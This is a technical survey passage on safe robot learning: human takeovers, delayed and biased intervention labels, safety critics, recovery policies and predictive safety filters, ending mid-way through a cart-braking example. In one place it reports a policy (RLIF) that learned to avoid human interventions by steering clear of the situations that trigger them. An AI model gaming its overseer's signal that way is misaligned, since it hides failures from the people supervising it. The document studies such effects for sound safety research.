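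Research on robot arms in 2026 has sharply reduced how often people intervene, but mainly by automating help with the task. It builds on HIL-SERL, in which an operator takes control of a learning robot whenever it needs correcting. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the operator's work goes into attempts that are safe but make no progress. Its system estimates progress, and a learned recovery policy takes over when the estimate stalls or falls for several steps. In five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Adding the failure forecaster and fallback of Li and colleagues to HIL-SERL instead lowered the human-controlled share only to 24.6%, which supports *UniIntervene*'s argument.

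Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, reduced human control to 0.77% of steps on a partly different set of tasks, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL on those tasks. The robot still got help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it from two automatic controllers. One steers the arm back toward a demonstrated path, and the other follows a program built around the structure of the task. In the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the program, the success rate fell to zero, so programming has replaced some of the operator's work.

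A person remained in charge of safety and intervened mostly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. The 0.77% figure includes only the steps on which this person held the controls, while the formula from Saunders and colleagues includes every step the person watches. Anyone who must be ready to intervene has to watch the whole run, which lasted 29 to 131 minutes, depending on the task.

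To reduce the time a person spends watching, a program would have to call them only when necessary. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that requests feedback only on the actions it is least certain about. It does so after each episode, which is fine for a simulator but too late to prevent a real accident. Saunders and colleagues set a stricter requirement. For any new kind of catastrophe, the program must either block the action itself or make sure a person is watching.

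There are also theoretical limits on how few questions an agent can safely ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an agent either keeps asking forever or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. Questions can become rare if the overseer's policy belongs to a class that standard methods can learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result to agents that also have a task to do, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of state dimensions grows. The upper bound on average loss per step shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of state dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million (2²²) times as many steps, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions.

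A program can also do the labelling while a person checks a sample. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses automated overseers to judge when someone should intervene on software agents. An independent annotator who reviewed 60 episodes agreed closely with one of the overseers (κ = 0.900, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is encouraging for common failures, but 60 episodes are far too few to reveal a miss rate of one in a thousand.

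General-purpose vision models could label camera images without human work, but their scores can be misleading. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, on a simulated racing car. They computed a safety score by comparing each image with captions describing safe and dangerous driving. The score fell about 20 steps before the car hit something, as a useful warning should. But it fell most when obstacles were far away, and it fell almost as much when the researchers negated the safe captions. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how closely the image resembled a racing car on a track, the scene common to all the captions. A car about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so a blocker trained on these scores could learn to block actions when the view is unusual and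 still miss an obstacle straight ahead.

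## Correcting late, inconsistent and biased intervention labels

In the Atari experiments, the game ran slowly enough for a person to judge every action before it took effect. Nobody can do that with a robot that acts many times a second. Instead, the person watches what the robot has just done, guesses what it will do next, and takes over if that seems dangerous. The recording shows when the person took over, but not which action created the danger. As with any action that a filter blocks, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

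Suppose a robot chooses 20 actions a second, and its filter's only fallback is full braking. The robot passes the last point from which it could brake before hitting a wall. Half a second later, a person takes over and steers it away. The robot takes ten actions in that half second, all of them hazardous for this filter because braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the builder labels every action before the takeover as safe, all ten get the wrong label.

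Across 120 takeovers, the number of catastrophic examples Saunders and colleagues needed in Pong, this mislabels 1,200 hazards as safe. If each takeover also supplies one correctly labelled hazard, a blocker that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss 91% of hazards. It would still do well on held-out records because their labels contain the same mistake.

Besides intervening late, people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and they take over for reasons other than danger. Errors from disagreement tend to average out as more labels come in, but errors from a shared delay or bias do not.

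### How late and how inconsistent people are

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot arm failing at manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. Over half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is 66 actions at 20 a second. Marking a video is easier than taking control of a moving robot, and on the repeats the operators already knew how the video ended.

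People often intervene late. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm that put blocks into matching holes. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths, some of which led to the wrong place. Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. Waiting did little harm in this task, since the usual result was a misplaced block, and people might act sooner if the robot could break something.

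In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) also observed delays in a driving simulator. The overseer sometimes didn't react in time, sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay with a simulated overseer for a humanoid robot that was too difficult for people to control. They trained policies with HG-DAgger, which imitates the overseer's corrections. With the same amount of data, the policy trained on late corrections failed about three times as often as the one trained on prompt corrections. Late corrections teach a policy to recover from a serious mistake, but not to avoid making it. For example, if a driver takes the wheel only when the car is about to hit a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not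 how to stay on the road.

### Takeovers for reasons other than danger

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied what prompts people to take over from a robot. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. They trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value V* of every state, which is higher when the robot is closer to success.

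If people responded to individual bad actions, the robot's actions should have been worse just before a takeover. In fact, their quality relative to the best available action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. Progress over the previous k steps,

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ),

was a better guide. Takeovers tended to follow periods in which the value had stopped rising or had fallen.

A rule based on this measure identified 61% of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions. But only 17.5% of the first rule's positive predictions were correct, so much of the timing of interventions remains unexplained. The participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect how they understood their job. The simulator also contained nothing valuable to protect.

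If operators mostly step in over stalled progress, as *UniIntervene* argued, a blocker trained on their takeovers could learn to block hesitation. It might prevent a robot from slowing down near a person but let it move quickly toward a wall.

The corrections were also unreliable. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, and 30% of the periods under human control left the robot further from success than before. These figures measure progress on the task, so they don't show whether the corrections made the robot safer. But a fallback that imitates the corrections would also learn many actions that don't help.

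Wang and colleagues found that the quality of the robot's path was not enough to predict when people would correct the robot, and a model that also included the arm's motion did better. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of this model's predictions, which suggests that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

Trust may also change when people intervene, but the direction is unclear. Zhu and colleagues assume that people wait longer as the robot improves, because they expect it to correct its own mistakes. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. A builder therefore can't assume that labels become later by a fixed amount during training.

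Whether a person intervenes also depends on the effort of taking over and the value of what might break. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even though the robot's movement is the same. If the controls are awkward, the person may not intervene in either case.

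### Labelling a window before the takeover

The simplest way to correct for late interventions is to move the label back in time. *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), a method by Spencer and colleagues, labels the states shortly before a takeover as bad. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the bad period ends shortly before the person returns control, since by then they have corrected the mistake. EIL labels states without an intervention as good, then trains a policy to avoid the bad states.

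In the braking example, a ten-step window would correct all 1,200 labels because the delay is always half a second. If the person reacts after two steps, the same window labels eight safe actions as hazards, and the filter becomes more conservative. If they react after 66 steps, it leaves 56 hazards labelled safe. A longer window misses fewer hazards but causes more false refusals, and no single length suits a person whose delay varies by several seconds.

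Zhu and colleagues tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover. Labelling all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, probably because many of them were harmless. Labelling everything outside the 5-step window as good also worked poorly. They got better results by labelling only states outside the 30-step window as good.

A builder can also have someone review the recordings, as Saunders and colleagues did when they corrected the Road Runner labels. The reviewer can pause and rewind, so reaction time no longer matters, and can discard takeovers that were only about speed. However, the operators in *GAINS* also watched recordings and still disagreed about the timing. It would help to have several people review the same takeovers and to leave the steps they disagree about unlabelled.

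### Asking the overseer how late they were

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses an estimate of the delay for each takeover. The overseer chooses one of four levels, either straight away or after all the data has been collected:

- Level 1: the agent made a minor mistake.
- Level 2: it made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
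- Level 3: it was about to fail unless someone intervened immediately.
- Level 4: it had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent failure.

LfDI treats this level, α, as the amount of error the person tolerated before acting. It learns a cost c(s, a) for each action by comparing equal-length segments of the recordings. Suppose segment i ended in a takeover and segment j did not. If αᵢ is at least as high as αⱼ, segment i must contain more error, because its total exceeded αᵢ while the total for segment j stayed at or below αⱼ. If αᵢ is lower, the comparison is inconclusive, since the person may have been more tolerant during segment j.

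With Cᵢ and Cⱼ for the total learned costs of the two segments, the predicted probability that segment i is worse is

P = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ)).

Training reduces the loss −ln P. If the two totals are equal, P is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If Cᵢ is higher by 2, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Individual actions don't need labels. Harmless actions appear in both kinds of segment, so they gain little cost, whereas actions that regularly precede takeovers gain a lot.

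These comparisons can't fix the overall level of the costs, because adding the same amount to every action leaves P unchanged. LfDI therefore has a second loss:

(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

It adds random noise ε to the overseer's action a* and trains the cost to match the size of the noise. This assumes that the overseer's own actions are good, which the *Q-OIL* results give reason to doubt.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human overseers in three simulated traffic scenes. The table gives the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

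| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

LfDI had its largest advantage on the highway, where it also had the most data (over 2,200 takeovers). At the intersection, its lead over EIL was only about one standard deviation. EIL's cars were the fastest on the highway but failed in every run, probably because EIL had learned that the actions before a late takeover were good.

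Part of LfDI's advantage came from extra runs without an overseer, in which the program automatically assigned level 4 to every failure. When Zhu and colleagues left out these runs, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 50%. Getting the lower rate on a real robot would require letting it crash.

The method also depends on people judging their own delay accurately. In another test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the levels overseers reported with the levels they had been asked to aim for. The failure rate rose to 58%, which was still lower than the other methods' rates. LfDI can't help if the original mistake happened before the segment began or the overseer never noticed it.

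LfDI uses its learned cost to train a driving policy. A filter could in principle block any action whose cost exceeds a threshold, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this, so their crash rates are weak evidence of how many hazards such a filter would miss.

### Modelling the decision to take over

Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, models why a person takes over or doesn't. The person compares the action a they would take with the action a′ they expect from the robot, and intervenes if the improvement seems worth the effort:

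P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Q is the value of an action, E is the average over what the person thinks the robot might do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the difference in value, minus the effort, into the probability of a takeover. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the robot's expected action and the effort is 1, that probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If the effort is 3, it falls to Φ(−1), or 16%. So when the controls are awkward, the absence of a takeover is only weak evidence that an action was safe.

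MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for what the overseer expects the robot to do. Together they learn to predict when the overseer will intervene and with which action. In most of the experiments, the overseers were simulated using MILE's own model of intervention, so those results can't show whether the model describes real people. Korkmaz and Bıyık also ran a study with ten people supervising a real robot arm. MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always predicting that nobody would intervene.

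The model accounts for effort, but it depends only on the current state and assumes that the person knows what the robot is likely to do. It therefore can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also can't separate danger from slowness, because both lower Q. For a filter, it would be more direct to give the overseer separate buttons for "dangerous" and "not getting anywhere", and to train only on presses of the first.

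### Learning from labels that remain noisy

Some methods leave the labels as they are and try to make learning less sensitive to errors in them. *RLIF* (2023) trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each intervention. The learning algorithm passes the penalty back to earlier actions, so nobody has to choose how many of them to label as bad. In simulation, overseers intervened either at random or when the agent's action was much worse than an expert's. An expert user also supervised a real robot inserting a peg.

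*GAINS* extends this idea to handle inconsistent interventions. Suppose people intervene after three out of ten similar actions, and each intervention carries a penalty of 1. An ordinary critic learns an average penalty of 0.3. *GAINS* learns the range of possible outcomes and favors actions whose worst outcomes are least bad, so occasional interventions count for more. Zhang and colleagues report a task success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. This suits a cautious filter, but it would also give more weight to unnecessary takeovers, and it doesn't correct a bias that all overseers share.

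Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, identify a different weakness in RLIF. In a simulated Moon landing, the overseer intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. Their alternative, RIFT, starts from an existing policy π₀ and maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ(−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω·D(π, π₀))].

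Here φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy π departs from π₀, ω sets how much that departure counts, and γ gives later steps less weight. Since π₀ already contained some knowledge of how to land, RIFT learned to land without triggering interventions.

Pronovost and colleagues then made the simulated overseer intervene a fixed number of steps late. RLIF's performance deteriorated, while RIFT's held up. RIFT also performed well despite random false alarms and missed interventions. But it made no meaningful improvement when π₀ had learned only from the intervention signal and so added no information about the task.

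A fixed delay is easier to handle than a person's varying delay. The choice of simulated overseer can also change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods using four real people and three kinds of simulated overseer. Only the overseer that responded to stalled progress gave the same ranking as the people. The ranking from an overseer that responded to poor individual actions favoured HG-DAgger, and most of the simulated overseers for RLIF and RIFT work this way. With real people, RLIF failed to learn the tasks in the time available.

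RIFT's robustness also doesn't transfer directly to a filter. RIFT limits how far wrong labels can move a policy from one that already works, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. A filter trained on the same late takeovers would still learn that the actions just before them were safe.

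## Learning a safety critic and a recovery policy

A safety critic learns from failures, such as collisions or dropped objects, instead of human takeovers, so its labels don't depend on how quickly a person reacts. The builder only has to record whether each state was a failure. Training then works backwards from the failures to the actions that led to them.

### Calculating the risk of an action

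Let c be 1 if the current state s is in the failure set and 0 if it isn't. A run ends as soon as it reaches a failure, so it contains at most one. The risk of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

c₀ is the value of c now, c₁ is its value one step later, and so on. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant failures count for less. E is the average over everything chance can affect, including the agent's later actions.

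If s is a failure state, the run is over and the risk is 1. Otherwise c₀ is 0 and every remaining term contains a factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves the same sum, starting from the next state s′ and the next action a′. The safety Bellman equation covers both cases:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) both train neural networks with this equation. For each recorded step, the program computes the right-hand side with a slowly changing copy of the network, then moves the network's estimate toward the result. A recorded crash first raises the estimated risk of the last action before it, then of the action before that, and so on.

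Without the discount, Q would be the probability of ever failing. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot subject to random disturbances will usually fail eventually from any state, so this probability can't be used to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The discount solves that problem, but Q then combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the filter refuses any action with a discounted risk above 0.2. An action that leads to certain failure 15 steps later scores 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, so the filter refuses it. An action with a 15% chance of failure on the next step, and no risk after that, scores 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.135, so the filter allows it. An agent that takes ten actions like the second, far enough apart for the critic to rate each separately, has about an 80% chance of failing.

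An action that leads to certain failure 16 steps later scores 0.185 and also passes. This is harmless if the machine can still avoid the failure later, but the car from the first section could not. At 30 metres per second and ten actions a second, it covers 3 metres per step and needs 56 metres to stop. A critic trained on driving that never brakes would not reject continuing until the car was 15 steps, or 45 metres, from the barrier, which is too close for it to stop in time.

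Raising the discount to 0.95 would extend the warning to 31 steps, or 93 metres. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount too far, high risk estimates spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. They settled on discounts between 0.5 and 0.85, depending on the task. With their thresholds, even an inevitable failure led to a refusal only in the last two to eight steps before it, again depending on the task.

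### Risk depends on who acts next

An action's risk score depends on later behaviour through the next action, a′. Suppose a robot moves carefully to a spot beside a ledge. If it then acts at random, with a 50% chance of driving off on its next action, the careful move scores 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.41, and the filter blocks it. If the chance of driving off is only 2%, the same move scores about 0.02.

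Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all of an agent's experience will overestimate the danger of its actions. Much of that experience comes from early, nearly random behaviour, so the critic learns to rate careful actions as dangerous because reckless ones followed them. But the training data must also be varied enough to include enough kinds of failure. They therefore train the critic on runs in which its current version already blocks the riskiest actions.

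A critic can also underestimate risk. If it learns from a skilled policy, it gives low risk scores to situations that only a skilled policy can escape. A filter that uses these scores with a less skilled fallback policy will let the agent enter situations that the fallback can't escape.

### Three designs from 2020

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, first trains an agent and a critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or with a robot that moves slowly. The agent then learns a new task with the critic's help. SQRL sets the probability of every action the critic rates above a risk threshold to zero and scales up the rest. It also uses the critic to train the policy to propose fewer risky actions. In tests on navigation, a four-legged walker and a five-fingered hand, SQRL had substantially fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than standard reinforcement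 learning and earlier safe methods, and it learned new tasks faster. But SQRL has no separate fallback, so if the policy proposes only risky actions, the filter has no safe action to switch to.

Recovery RL adds a recovery policy, which chooses the action whenever the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above the threshold. The recovery policy is trained only to lower that estimate, and the task policy only to earn reward. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded failures and keep learning as the agent practises.

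Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. One is a neural network that learns directly which actions have the lowest estimated risk. The other plans with a learned model of the environment and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total estimated risk. The two policies performed similarly well in navigation tasks. When a simulated gripper had to pull out one block without toppling the others, the planner did much better, possibly because planning several steps ahead made up for errors in the critic.

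They measured performance by dividing the number of successes by the number of failures, after adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks. This ratio is a poor guide to safety on its own, since a method can raise it by succeeding more often without failing less. In the block task, however, Recovery RL with the planner had the most successes and the fewest failures.

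They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The policies saw only small images from an overhead camera. The critic started with 6,000 steps recorded by steering the arm into the nearest obstacle, and 649 of those steps contained a collision. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the better of two comparison methods. They ran each of these methods only three times and did not test the other four comparison methods on the robot.

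Performance in the block task dropped sharply without the recorded failures, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning during practice. The agent rarely succeeded unless the outcome of each replaced action was credited to the action the task policy had proposed. The full set of 20,000 recorded steps included 363 with a failure, but 1,000 steps were enough for good results, and performance fell significantly with fewer.

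Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, took a different approach and made the critic overestimate risk on purpose. They added a term to its training loss:

α · (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]).

Minimising this loss lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises that of actions the current policy would choose. The increase is therefore largest for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain, and the weight α controls its size.

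The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if all the estimates are above the threshold. The threshold depends on how often the agent failed in the previous round of training. If it failed more often than the builder allows, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can be that low, so the agent always takes the lowest-risk action it has drawn. In five simulated tasks, this method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

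### What the guarantees assume

SQRL's masking keeps risk below the threshold only if the critic is accurate. Recovery RL also needs the recovery policy to lower the risk in practice. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the theory behind Recovery RL as informal. Part of it assumes that the critic and recovery policy stop changing after the initial training, but both kept learning in their experiments.

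Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an explicit bound. With high probability, a newly updated policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

χ is the failure probability the builder allows, and ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate with a limited number of runs. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and ε is the largest effect that one step of the new policy has on risk in any state.

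The last term can easily make the bound too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400ε, so an ε of just 0.001 makes it 1.4. The bound is then uninformative unless the critic overestimates risk by enough to offset the term. Because Δ is an average over states, a critic can also satisfy the bound while underestimating the risk of particular hazards.

The bound also allows for some failures, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider unavoidable for an agent that starts without recorded ones.

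### Recording the worst margin instead

A critic can instead predict how close the machine will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failing. This is the idea behind Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which control theorists use to compute exact unsafe sets for simple machines. Let l(s) be the signed distance from state s to the failure set, negative inside the set. The value of a state is the smallest l the machine will reach from there if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. The machine can stay out of the failure set if the value is positive but not if it is negative.

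For the parcel robot in the first section, the value is its distance from the wall minus its braking distance. This was 0.05 metres after the robot held its speed and −0.06 metres after it accelerated. Unlike a risk score, this value does not depend on what the task policy does next.

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, trained a critic with the update

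Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{l(s), Q(s′, a′)},

where a′ comes from a second policy that learns only to stay safe. The minimum carries the worst future distance back to earlier states. The discount keeps training stable but can hide a hazard. If a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and the next value is −0.04, a discount of 0.9 gives 0.05 − 0.036, or 0.014, and the filter accepts the action. A discount of 0.99 gives −0.035. Chen and colleagues also add a safety margin, so their filter intervenes before the value reaches zero.

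Chen and colleagues compared this update with those of SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics on two simple problems with known answers. A particle had to stay within a segment of a line, and a car moving at constant speed had to reach a circle. All three critics learned from the same randomly generated actions. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a critic rates a random safe example as safer than a random unsafe one. The reachability critic scored close to 1 on both problems. SQRL's critic did reasonably well with the particle but not with the car, and the conservative critic did worse than SQRL's on both. Overestimating all risks equally would not have changed the ranking, so the conservative critic must have overestimated some risks much more than others.

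The comparison favoured reachability because its critic received distances, while the others received only labels showing whether a failure had occurred. In practice, distances also let the critic learn from safe driving, because a car can measure how far it is from an obstacle without hitting it. The method is harder to use for failures with no obvious distance, such as a cup slipping out of a gripper. AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks examples, so it doesn't show how many hazards a filter would miss at a given threshold.

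### Recent work on robots

Li and colleagues' failure-aware method replaces Recovery RL's critic with a short simulation. A world model predicts the next few steps under the task policy and estimates the chance of failure at each step. The filter adds up these estimates, giving later steps less weight, and switches to the recovery policy if the total exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues kept both the world model and the recovery policy fixed during practice, because there were too few failures to keep training the recovery policy safely.

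They then replaced one part at a time in their four simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of failed episodes over a million steps of practice.

| Task | Full method | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner instead of the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
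| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, where using Recovery RL's critic instead led to 92% more failures. With the vase, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The planner did worse than the recovery policy in every task, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues found the opposite with the blocks. This is probably because Li and colleagues' recovery policy could imitate successful recoveries, while the earlier one learned only from the critic's scores.

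The filter did not hinder learning on a real robot arm. After training, the filtered arm scored about the same as an unfiltered one on two tasks and higher on the third, which required pushing an object around a flower that a person kept moving.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a safety critic without using the Bellman equation. The critic estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps. They label states directly from recordings, marking a state unsafe if the robot fell within that time. Later falls count for less in training because it is less certain that the state caused them.

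Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each set, much as intrinsic fear did, so that the critic doesn't forget falls once they become rare. This distorts the critic's probabilities. If 1% of real examples are unsafe but half of each batch is, an example with a true risk of 1% gets an estimate of about 50%. The builder then has to set the threshold using examples in their natural proportions.

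The best window was 25 steps, or half a second. A longer window can give earlier warning, but a 50-step window made the critic harder to train and too cautious, and sometimes led to more falls. With the 25-step window, the robot stayed up more often under random pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground than with no filter or a filter that looked one step ahead. Ju and colleagues have not tested the filter on a real robot.

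Their filter adjusts the proposed action just enough to meet the critics' safety constraint, instead of switching to a fallback. It relies on the more pessimistic estimates from several critics. However, when those estimates differ, the filter treats them as uncertain and allows a larger violation of the constraint, so it makes a smaller correction. This prevents drastic changes based on a doubtful estimate, but it can also weaken the filter in unfamiliar situations.

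### Scores that are not probabilities

Jang and colleagues argue that most learned critics produce scores with no fixed relation to the actual probability of staying safe. A filter that uses them can therefore be inconsistent or needlessly cautious. Their alternative starts from an undiscounted rule: the chance of surviving t + 1 steps is the average chance of surviving t steps from the next state and action. Repeating this calculation many times gives a simple pattern,

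P(safe for t steps) ≈ C · ψ(s, a) · ρᵗ.

C is a constant. The number ρ describes the policy as a whole. If ρ is 0.999, the chance of survival falls by 0.1% per step in the long run and halves about every 693 steps. The function ψ compares individual actions. Taking an action with half the ψ of another gives half the chance of surviving to any distant time. EigenSafe learns both ρ and ψ from recordings.

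In one experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. The safety critic learned from 150 successful attempts and 203 that ended in a spill or collision. At each step, a policy proposed 50 actions and the filter chose one based on its safety score. In 20 trials per setting, the best filter was safer than a policy trained only on the successes. In one unfiltered run, the score dropped when the robot had a poor grip on the bowl, well before the almonds spilled.

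EigenSafe's scores match probability most closely over long periods, so they are less reliable for a failure that is about to happen. They also describe the behaviour in the recordings, which differs from the behaviour that results when a filter chooses different actions. EigenSafe therefore still needs testing as a complete filter to measure how often it misses failures.

### How hazards get through

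A critic trained on too few failures won't reliably assign a high risk to an unfamiliar one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unable to distinguish safe states from states missing from the data. Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend using recordings of different kinds of failure.

Approximation errors also cause misses, particularly when a filter searches for the action with the best score. The safest-looking of 50 candidates is often one whose safety the critic has overestimated. In the almond test, choosing higher-scoring actions generally led to safer behaviour, but always choosing the highest-scoring one did not, and choosing the tenth-highest worked best. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the top-scoring actions being unlike those in the data. Recovery RL is open to the same problem because its recovery policy learns to choose actions with low risk estimates,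 including wrong ones. It reduces the problem by training two critics and using the higher risk estimate. Conservative Safety Critics addresses it by raising the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions.

Even when the critic predicts a failure, the recovery policy may not be able to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened.

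| Task | Learned recovery policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| da Vinci robot | 0% | not tested |

With the blocks, the critic nearly always gave a warning, but the recovery policy could not use it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a critic could be used to call for human help instead. On the da Vinci robot, the critic gave no warning before any of the collisions, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented them. The percentages may still overstate the critic's performance, because they attribute a failure to the recovery policy even if the warning came too late for any policy to recover. In such cases, the critic had missed an earlier hazard.

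Chen and colleagues found that a fixed fallback became inadequate as the agent improved. Their fallback for a simulated racing car was based on a simple model of steering. It braked as hard as possible and steered toward the middle of the track. This let an untrained agent complete nearly 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% without the fallback. The agent then learned to drive faster while avoiding interventions. At the higher speed, the fallback made the car lose its grip and spin, and the agent completed less of the lap than before. A fallback that learned along with the agent recovered more smoothly.

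Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that the recovery policy has a high probability of choosing a safe action in any state. No policy can meet this assumption in the unsafe set, so the critic has to intervene before the agent enters it. How early it must intervene depends on what the recovery policy can do at the speeds the trained agent will reach.

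## Checking an action by planning a safe way out

Before every action, a predictive safety filter runs a new search for a way out from the machine's current position and speed, rather than relying on a learned recovery policy.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive safety filter designed to work with any learning agent. At each step, the filter changes the agent's proposed action only as much as needed to keep a safe plan available.

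### The optimisation problem

Let s be the current state, a the proposed action, and f the model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The filter looks for a plan of N actions, a₀ to a_{N−1}, that

minimises ‖a₀ − a‖

while meeting these conditions at every step i from 0 to N − 1:

- s₀ = s and sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ): the plan starts from the current state and follows the model.
- sᵢ ∉ F: the plan never enters the failure set F.
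- aᵢ ∈ A: the machine is physically able to carry out each action.
- (sᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ C: the plan stays where the model is reliable.
- s_N ∈ T: the plan ends in the terminal set T.

The filter applies only the first action, a₀, and then solves the problem again from the next state. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action a, then a₀ = a and the filter changes nothing. The rest of the plan is only an escape route, so it doesn't have to make progress on the task.

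The terminal set contains states from which the builder already knows how to keep the machine safe forever. For a cart, it could be every state in which the cart is stationary. If plans didn't have to end in this set, a plan could end just before a crash and still count as safe. The terminal set can be small and easy to verify, because the filter also accepts every state from which it can reach that set in N steps. The filter finds these states while running, so nobody has to compute the whole unsafe set in advance.

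### A cart heading for a wall

Suppose a cart is 1.2 metres from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The agent proposes full acceleration. After one step, the cart would be 0.99 metres from the wall and moving at 2.2 m/s, and it would need 2.2²/(2 × 2), or 1.21 metres, to stop. No safe plan starts with that action, so the filter rejects it.

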